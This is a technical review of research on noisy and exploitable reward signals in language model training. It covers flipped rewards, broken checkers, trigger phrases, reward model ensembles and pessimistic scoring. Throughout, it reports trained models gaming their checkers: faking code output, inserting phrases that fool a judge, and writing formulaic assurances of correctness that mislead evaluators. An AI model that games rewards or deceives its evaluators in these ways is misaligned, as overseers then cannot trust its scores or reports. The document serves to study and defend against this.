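The best-known result on noise tolerance comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward for randomly chosen questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions ($J=0.2$), the model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with correct rewards. Training failed when rewards were reversed on 50% of questions ($J=0$).

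The tolerance depends heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same benchmark fell to zero when rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at $J = 0.4$. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

In another experiment, they stopped checking Qwen's answers and instead rewarded 40 stock phrases of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Its score still peaked at 70.2%. Much of the gain evidently came from bringing out abilities the model already had, so a peak of 72% under noisy rewards is weak evidence that it learned from the correct part of the signal. The phrase reward was also exploitable. As training went on, the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space before giving an answer, and its accuracy declined.

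The harm also depends on whether rewards are flipped for single answers or for all the answers to a question together. Lv and colleagues flipped them together because they expected flips of single answers to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the opposite on short Python exercises, where each program's true reward is the share of tests it passes. The table shows the best validation reward for a flip rate of 10%.

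| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct checker) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All programs for a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| All tests of one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reversing a whole group turns every reward $r$ into $1-r$, which flips the sign of every advantage and turns the ranking within the group upside down. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the true one, and $1-2p$ equals $J$ for symmetric errors. Flipping the rewards of single answers scrambles the ranking instead, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then distorts the advantages in ways that don't average out as simply. The disagreement is not settled, because several of these settings had only one or two runs, and Lv and colleagues used a different algorithm that doesn't normalize within groups.

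Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted their results. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak reward of 0.871. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704, and the true reward then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. One run per judge is too few to tell whether the number of its errors or their pattern explains the worse result. The flip experiments used new random noise each time a problem came up, so Plesner and colleagues don't claim robustness to persistent biases.

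### One arithmetic task with several broken checkers

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) isolated the pattern by training models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, both without instruction tuning, for 500 steps each on new problems, with four answers per problem, using an algorithm closely related to GRPO. With a correct checker, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to roughly 90%.

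They then broke the checker in a single way for each run. Some versions made random errors. Others rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting, accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one, or accepted any answer containing a certain word. The table shows accuracy on 500 fresh problems after training.

| Checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
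| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort these results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors delayed learning, though when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13 points behind at the end of training. Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected.

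The plateaus came from false positives that were easy to trigger but didn't stop the models from working correctly. With the 10% tolerance, the checker accepted nearly every answer by about step 50. Once all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and learning stops. With "Certainly", the models mostly put the word at the start and then did the arithmetic as before.

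With "python", the models began writing imitation code followed by an invented output, and their accuracy collapsed. $J$ does not predict this collapse. The checker still accepted every correct answer, so its FNR was zero and $J=1-\mathrm{FPR}$ could not be negative. But $J$ compares correct answers with wrong ones, while training was in effect selecting between two ways of answering. Early in training, ordinary arithmetic earned the reward about one time in five, while imitation code earned it every time.

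Although training collapsed with a checker that seldom erred at the start, it succeeded with one that rejected every answer in English. The second checker's FNR began close to 100%, so $J$ was near zero. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Accuracy then rose, after a longer delay than in the other runs.

### What makes a trigger dangerous

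To predict these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. It is the average advantage that a correct checker would give to the answers containing the trigger:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of those answers and $A^*$ is the advantage under the true reward. Suppose one of four answers is correct. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A word that appears only in a wrong answer has a conditional advantage of −0.58. If it appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, the average is +0.58.

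They collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of OLMo's answers before training. They used about 60 of these as triggers, each in a separate training run.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

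Rewarding a frequent phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers causes collapse. For example, rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat its instructions without solving the problem. Rewarding a phrase that tends to accompany correct answers causes a plateau, even if the phrase is less frequent at first, because it becomes more common as the model learns to solve the problem. A less frequent phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers fades as accuracy improves, before the model can exploit it.

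This diagnosis is useful, but a developer can compute the conditional advantage only with trustworthy labels for a sample of the starting policy's answers. The experiment also didn't test any phrase rarer than 5%. In a separate run, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", and its training looked normal. A longer search, or a model that looks for weaknesses in its checker, might find triggers that a small sample misses.

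Lowering a checker's error rate can even make the trained model worse. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted approximate answers and kept only the half of its tolerance range above the right answer, or only the half below it. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training. After training, accuracy was lower than with the original tolerance, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

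Noise protected against a bias in this experiment too. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and Qwen eventually recovered to a mediocre level. At 50%, training was nearly normal and the models didn't exploit the word, probably because accurate arithmetic eventually earns more reward than a trick that works half the time.

Some remedies for noise would remove this protection. Suppose a trick works on a judge 80% of the time, independently on each query, and a developer replaces the single verdict with a majority vote of five. The trick then works 94% of the time. The vote would reduce random errors but make the exploit more reliable. Egashira and colleagues did not test such a vote, but their runs at 80% and 100% suggest an exploit's reliability can matter.

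### Alternating with a correct checker

Sometimes developers have a correct checker but find it impractical to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues therefore alternated between a broken checker and the correct one. Using the correct checker once every 10 steps turned most of the plateaus into delays but only slowed the "python" collapse. Using it every second step prevented the collapse.

In most cases the policy kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning, and the broken checker's FPR still rose to 100%. The broken checker then accepted every answer and provided no learning signal, so the policy learned only from the steps with the correct checker. Alternation therefore also helps with exploitable errors, since it recovers much of the lost true reward. But the surviving trigger still fools the broken checker, which is a problem if developers later use that checker to monitor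 the policy.

### Errors the policy cannot exploit

Systematic false positives do less harm if the policy can't easily produce the answers that trigger them. Egashira and colleagues tried checkers that accepted any answer whose length fell within a narrow range. The models had trouble hitting most of the ranges, so the false positive rate stayed below 30% and learning only slowed. A range around 300 tokens did more harm, probably because ordinary correct answers were about that long.

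Real test suites can behave similarly. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small Qwen coding model on 250 Python exercises, with five runs using the original suite of about three tests per exercise and five using a separate suite of about 105. Everything else was the same. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but training with the larger suite improved scores on new exercises by only 0.2 points, and the analysis made a gap above 0.75 points unlikely.

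Nearly half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite really were wrong, and the rest exposed faults in the larger suite or its reference solutions. But the share of undeserved passes did not grow during training, and Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model already made and taught it no new exploit. An undeserved pass here required a specific wrong program for a specific exercise, whereas "python" worked on every problem, so the policy had no general habit to learn. Two other model families gave similar results, but all three models had 1–1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable one might discover what the weak tests have in common.

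The effect of a wrong answer key also depends on what the policy can produce. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key inactive if the policy never gives the answer it contains. Every attempt then scores zero, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. With 800 training problems, raising the share of inactive keys from 10% to 50% lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 44.5 to 36.1, still above its starting score of 24.8. An active key contains a wrong answer that the policy sometimes gives, so training reinforces the mistake.

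Researchers disagree about how much active keys hurt. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models generalized even when almost all the keys contained the models' own most common mistakes, while Llama models overfitted. A research summary from the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) attributes earlier reports of such tolerance to supposedly wrong answers that were actually correct, and puts the true loss at over 9%.

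### Which remedies researchers have tested on which errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards in *Checking the Checkers* and also concluded that the outcome depends on the kind of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that it cannot trigger either erode accuracy gradually or do little damage. On this view, the claims that an imperfect checker is good enough and that noisy data is destructive are both defensible, because they rest on experiments with different errors.

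Their survey also compares remedies. The table condenses their findings.

| Remedy | Errors it has faced in tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the training signal for known error rates | Errors at fixed rates; rejected formats; errors of real reward models | Needs the rates; failed on wrong keys based on the model's own mistakes |
| Regularization designed for noise | Randomly corrupted labels | Results vary with the base model |
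| Stronger checkers | Correct answers rejected by rules; hacking of a judge | Small gains; studies rarely report the new checker's false positives |
| Training a judge to resist known tricks | Short phrases that fool it | One pairing of policy and judge; some tests only outside training |
| Checks of an answer's structure | Shortcuts in a logic task; hacking of a model that scores reasoning steps | Specific to the task |
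| Audits of the training data | Wrong labels; weak tests; hacking copied from examples | Covers only what auditors examine |
| Securing the test environment | Exploits of graders and test programs | Mostly tried in evaluation, not training |
| Occasional use of a correct checker | Plateaus and collapse | Needs it on 10–50% of steps; trigger survives |
| Detecting hacking or suppressing it inside the model | Onset of hacking; policies that rewrite their tests | Mostly detects; needs access to the model's internals |
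| Combining several judges | Judges with shared errors; phrases that fool them | No tests in reinforcement learning |

Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The evidence is thinnest for remedies built for noise. Nobody had tested the corrections for known error rates against an exploitable false positive, so a developer can't infer from their success on random flips how they would handle a trigger like "python". An untested remedy might still work, but a developer would have to judge that from how it operates.

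The evidence is narrow in other ways. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most used mathematics problems, few trained a policy with more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run. The reliance on Qwen is a particular concern because random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. One disputed explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given 60% of the text of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

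Egashira and colleagues avoid that problem in their arithmetic experiments by generating new sums. Their main results held across three runs per setting and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but the loopholes were artificial and the task was simple. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the graders used for agents that carry out long tasks with tools, but no training studies of such agents. In one audit, an automated attacker got a known-wrong patch past the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of software repairs.

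## Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores the developer combines into one proxy reward. If a policy finds a kind of answer that one reward model overrates by accident, another model trained with different random choices will probably not make the same mistake, so the average of the two scores overrates the answer only half as much. Averaging shrinks the errors that differ between members but leaves their shared error. An ensemble therefore helps less against a bias the more its members share it.

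### Building an ensemble

Developers build most ensembles by separately fine-tuning copies of one pretrained language model on the same comparisons. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) varied only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the score layer and the order of the training data. Training each copy on a separate set of comparisons would make the copies' sampling errors independent, but each copy would see less data. Coste and colleagues gave every copy the full dataset because copies trained on less of it performed worse.

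Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also built a kind of ensemble that takes more compute. They pretrained several language models with different seeds and turned each one into a reward model. They call this a pretrain ensemble, as opposed to a fine-tune ensemble, whose members all start from the same pretrained model.

Ensembles need less compute when their members share most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation (2024)* gave a single model three separate output layers, which also reduced overoptimization compared with an ordinary reward model. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning (2026)*, describes a variant that trains a small set of add-on weights (a LoRA adapter) for each member. This variant worked better than separate output layers. But members that share more of the network are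 likely to share more of their errors.

The usual way to combine the scores is to take their mean, and the main alternative is the median. Suppose five reward models would give a response the same score, but a trick adds one point to the scores from two of them. The mean rises by 0.4 and the median doesn't change. If the trick works on three models, the mean rises by 0.6 and the median by a full point. The median is therefore better than the mean against errors that affect a minority of the models, but worse against errors that affect a majority.

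Using the median also requires a change to the training loss. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so it may differ between members, and by different amounts for each prompt. In a mean, these differences add the same constant to every answer to a prompt and don't affect the ranking, but they can change which member supplies the median. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. In their experiments, the choice of rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

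### Ten members that count as two

Let $e_j$ be the error in member $j$'s score for a response. Suppose that each of the $J$ members has error variance $s^2$ and that the errors of two members have an average correlation of $r$. ($J$ is the number of members here, not Youden's index.) The variance of the mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $J^2$. There are $J$ variances of $s^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $rs^2$, so

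$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{Js^2+J(J-1)rs^2}{J^2}=s^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{(J-1)r}{J}\right).$$

With independent errors, $r=0$ and the variance falls to $s^2/J$. With positively correlated errors it approaches $rs^2$, and no number of members can bring it lower. To express this as an effective number of members, we can ask how many independent members would have the same variance:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)r}.$$

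At $r=0.4$, ten members count as 10/4.6, or about 2.2. The limit for large $J$ is $1/r$, which is 2.5.

| Members | Effective number at r = 0.4 | Standard deviation of the mean error, relative to one member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 84% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 72% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 68% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 64% |

Reward models trained on the same comparisons share the chance errors in those comparisons, so an error they share isn't necessarily bias. If a rater clicked the wrong button, every model trains on the wrong label. Averaging more models evens out the random variation between training runs, but removing the noise in the labels requires new labels.

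In the selection model of quality, bias and noise, averaging reduces the noise variance but not a shared bias, so it can strengthen selection for that bias. Training against the ensemble also favors exploits that work on every member. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, an error of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds by about 150 if all members share it. If only one of five members makes the error, the mean rises by 0.1 and the odds are multiplied by only 2.7.

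Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a bound on how much best-of-K can overstate the quality of its winner. Let $z_k$ be the error in the ensemble's mean score for candidate $k$, and let $v$ be its variance. They assume that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. Then for any positive $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big]\;\le\;\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

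The first step replaces the largest of $K$ exponentials by their sum, and the second uses the assumption about large errors. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{overstatement}\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

Any error that is the same for all answers to a prompt is added to this, but it doesn't affect which answer wins. The chosen answer is worse than the best candidate by at most twice the bound.

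For best-of-100 with a single reward model, the bound is $3.03s$. Ten members with $r=0.4$ lower it to $2.06s$, and even an unlimited number would lower it only to $1.92s$. But the bound returns to $3.03s$ if the developer uses the ten members to pick from about 22,000 candidates instead of 100. In general, an ensemble equivalent to $n$ independent members has the same bound with $K^n$ candidates as a single member has with $K$.

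The bound is often loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. A more serious limitation is the assumption about large errors, which excludes a rare exploit that receives a huge reward. Afrin and Shihab also do not extend the guarantee to a policy trained against the ensemble, because training can change the error distribution.

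### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In one condition, they mislabeled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then used ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, combining the scores with a plain mean or one of two pessimistic rules. Across these three methods, final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher with the mislabeled pairs. With label noise, the plain mean still led to overoptimization.

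Coste and colleagues point out that a mean still rewards an answer that one member greatly overrates. When they trained a policy against the mean of reward models with noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5 times. The policy was therefore moving toward answers on which the members disagreed, which supports this explanation. Ensembles of four and five performed about equally well, which fits how quickly the effective number of members levels off.

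The gold model supplied all the preference labels in this experiment, and the mislabeling was random. The experiment therefore tested ensembles against random errors and bad extrapolation, but not against consistently biased labels. The gold model may also have been biased, and any bias the proxies learned from it would have counted as quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task was writing summaries consistent with their source. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

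The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The largest ones agreed with human choices about Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. Models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's top choice markedly lower than models from the same run did. Part of the error therefore comes from chance differences between pretraining runs, and all reward models built on the same pretrained model share it.

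We can express this by splitting a member's error into three independent parts. Let $A$ be the variance of the error that all members share, whatever their seeds. Let $P$ be the variance due to the pretraining run and $F$ the variance due to the fine-tuning run. The variance of the mean error is then

$$A+P+\frac{F}{J}\ \text{ for a fine-tune ensemble},\qquad A+\frac{P+F}{J}\ \text{ for a pretrain ensemble}.$$

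With the invented values $A=0.4$ and $P=F=0.3$, averaging five members reduces the variance from 1 to 0.76 in a fine-tune ensemble and to 0.52 in a pretrain ensemble.

The measured results had the same order. With best-of-K on Reddit summaries, the chosen summaries beat ordinary ones on average 85.3% of the time for a single large reward model, 87.3% for fine-tune ensembles and 90% for pretrain ensembles. Pretrain ensembles also did best in reinforcement learning. The evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble members' errors. Evaluation with a different language model, not trained on this data, showed more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

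Pretrain ensembles did not stop the policies from developing a few crude patterns. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against three of the five members, or against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against the ensemble for Reddit summaries doubled both the length of the summaries and a measure of how much text they copied from the post. Policies trained for consistency with the source wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which left fewer details that could contradict the source. This happened with every member, and ensembles helped little on that task.

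Raters preferred slightly longer summaries, which may explain some of the extra length, but they showed no preference for lists in the data, so human taste does not obviously explain the lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when the policy moves far from the training data. If so, changing seeds is not enough to make them disagree there.

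### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of ten reward models takes about ten times as much computation to score an answer as a single model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by averaging the models' parameters into one network. This works when the models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because their parameters stay close enough together, though averaging would usually ruin a neural network. The models in *WARM* differed in data order, learning rate and the fine-tuning checkpoint from which they started. The method cannot combine models from different pretraining runs, the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

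Compared with averaging scores, averaging weights also reduces the influence of rare features more than that of common ones. Ramé and colleagues show this with a simple network in which the first layer selects features and the second determines how much each one counts toward the score. Suppose a training run learns to use a certain feature with probability $p$. Averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's influence proportional to $p$, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to $p^2$, because each layer contributes a factor of $p$.

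| Share of runs that learn the feature | Influence when averaging scores | Influence when averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When a training run memorizes a wrong label, it tends to rely on features that other runs don't learn, and weight averaging suppresses these features. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, weight averaging reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than score averaging did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. However, a bias that every run learns keeps its full influence. If longer summaries won more often in the data, all the runs are likely to learn to favor length. Weight averaging can then strengthen this preference relative to any quality feature that only some runs learn.

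In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The control score still fell eventually, and averaging ten models instead of six delayed the fall but did not raise the peak. The same language model labeled the training data and judged the comparisons, so it would have counted any bias in its labels as quality.

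*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested weight averaging on biased data. The better answers in its comparisons tended to contain an irrelevant feature, so reward models learned to favor the feature along with quality. With a weight-averaged reward model, the share of the policy's answers that contained the feature rose to 100%, as it did with an ordinary reward model. Two other methods meant to make reward models robust held the share to at most 59% and 67%, but the policy's answers also improved much less. The $p^2$ rule predicts the weight-averaging result for a feature that every run learns.

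In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) made eight copies of certain layers in a reward model, trained them together so that different copies handled different inputs, and then merged the copies into one. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model and enough active copies, training against the merged reward model generally gave higher gold scores than training against the mean of four reward models or a weight average of three, but the scores still declined after their peak. Here too, the gold model had trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so the experiment could not reveal a bias in that data.

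### Judges from different developers

A developer can also build a panel from different companies' models. These differ in architecture, pretraining data and later training, so we might expect their errors to be close to independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors were among nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

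The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the number above about 2.6. Two other datasets gave similar numbers.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
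| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and modeling their individual error rates. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual judges and independent ones, even when they used the correct answers.

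Some of this shared error may come from mistakes in the answer key. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in the measure of quality looks exactly like an error common to all judges, because a wrong key makes every judge who answers correctly appear wrong. People disagree on many of Kohli's items, so some majority answers are open to dispute. But the judges also seemed biased toward "contradiction". It made up 51% of their errors on the items that all nine got wrong, although it was the correct answer for only 16.5% of items.

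The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs trustworthy labels to know which judge is best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. An audit by Afrin and Shihab used five judges to pick from 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The five together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and a single judge chosen on separate data did no better than the mean of the five. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean at picking correct answers. In another of their audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.56.

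Kohli's judges scored fixed items that nobody had written to fool them. Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on evaluators because it trains the policy to raise their scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without checking its answers. The reward was the logarithm of an evaluator model's estimated probability that the answer was correct. When the policy served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the true answers. In longer runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the policy had learned to write formulaic assurances of correctness that the evaluator accepted.

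Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother during training, but accuracy still collapsed late, as before. The policy again learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded even though the answers were wrong.

This result is more striking because the reward averaged the logarithms of four evaluators' probabilities. An evaluator that gives an answer a 1% chance of being correct contributes −4.6, which lowers the average by more than a point. A single very low probability would have reduced the reward substantially, so the policy probably had to mislead nearly all the evaluators at least partly. Using evaluators with different origins did not prevent this manipulation. However, the models were small by current standards, and the same patterns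 might not have misled stronger ones.

### When the members' biases differ

Ensembles can reduce a systematic error if its cause differs between members. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines such an error in policies that reward themselves by answering a question several times and treating the most common answer as correct. If the policy is confidently wrong, it rewards its own mistake and becomes more confident. The error is systematic for that policy because more samples from it would only confirm the mistake.

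Tan and colleagues updated several policies on separate parts of the question set and pooled their answers. Suppose one policy gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time, while two others give the right answer 60% of the time and that same wrong answer 20% of the time. In the pool, the right answer leads by 47% to 37%, so the first policy is no longer rewarded for its mistake. Pooling would not help if all three policies favored the same wrong answer.

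This method performed 6.2% better than the best approach with a single self-rewarding policy and came within 3.6% of training with verified answers. Averaging accounts for only part of the gain, because the method also adjusts the reward to the pool's confidence and trains less on answers that the policies dispute. Still, Tan and colleagues measured less self-confirming bias, so the gain did not come only from removing chance errors. Pretrain ensembles work for a similar reason. An accident of one pretraining run gives every reward model built on it the same bias, but these accidents vary between runs.

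Averaging reward models with different seeds or from different model families cannot remove a bias that comes from the raters. If every rater gives longer summaries a bonus of 0.5, the average will keep it. If half the models learned from raters who don't care about length, the bonus would fall to 0.25. Removing it completely would take raters who prefer shorter summaries, or a different instruction about length. Averaging cancels biases only to the extent that they have opposite signs, so the models' average bias remains.

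For averaging to reduce the reward for a false claim about a document, the ensemble's members need different information. If only one evaluator in ten can open the document and the claim fools the others, the mean score still includes nine tenths of the undeserved credit, and the median includes all of it. The informed evaluator would need much more than an equal vote. None of these experiments tested an ensemble whose members learned from raters with different tastes or had access to different facts.

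Rentschler and Roberts tested giving the evaluator the true answers to a small fraction of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable in long runs when the evaluator had 10% of the answers, and declined only slightly when it had 1%. The policy seems to have been its own evaluator in these runs, so training may have improved the evaluator too. A fixed judge might therefore need more true answers. Still, a few true answers did more to prevent the collapse than three additional evaluators.

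## Penalizing uncertain rewards

Averaging an ensemble's scores discards information about how much its members disagree. A pessimistic rule uses that disagreement to lower a response's score when little evidence supports it, so a policy gains less from a chance overestimate. This works against errors that the uncertainty estimate can detect. But a bias that every reward model learned from plentiful data causes little disagreement, and a pessimistic rule may then score the biased response above a better one that the data cover less well.

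### From uncertainty to a lower score

In pessimistic methods, the developer estimates how uncertain each score is, subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, and optimizes the policy against the lowered score (or uses that score to pick the best of K responses).

The most common estimate of uncertainty is the spread of an ensemble's scores. Another is the distance between a response and the training data, measured in a reward model's internal features. A developer can also train a distributional reward model, which outputs a probability distribution over the reward instead of a single number.

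If the members' scores for a response are $r_1,\dots,r_J$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual rules for the lowered score are

$$\min_j r_j,\qquad \mu-k\sigma,\qquad \mu-\lambda\sigma^2.$$

The middle rule is a lower confidence bound. If errors are normally distributed and $\sigma$ measures them correctly, the true reward is above $\mu-2\sigma$ about 98% of the time. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tried two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

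Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these two rules and the plain mean from one formula. Let $p$ be the developer's distribution over the possible rewards of a response. An imaginary adversary replaces it with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays a price $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence for doing so. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

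$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary's best choice is $Q\propto p\,e^{-r/\beta}$, and substituting it gives the right-hand side. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so the score is close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the score approaches the minimum. If $p$ is normal, the score is $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

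Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two flag it with low scores. Suppose the high scores are 1 and the low scores are −1.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus σ²/2β |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the variance rule scores the response almost two points below the lowest score any member gave it, a larger penalty than the ensemble supports. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, because a handful of members is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% of its value when there are five members.

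Penalizing uncertainty is also a choice to protect against the worst case, and probability theory alone doesn't require it. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment of the same objective gives the formula with its signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises a response's score.

Using the minimum score in an ensemble can help against evaluator manipulation. If one evaluator can open the document and catches a false claim, its low score becomes the ensemble's score, even if all the others score the response highly. But an evaluator that wrongly gives a good response a low score also sets the ensemble's score, and the minimum doesn't help if no evaluator can check the claim.

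### A guarantee with two premises

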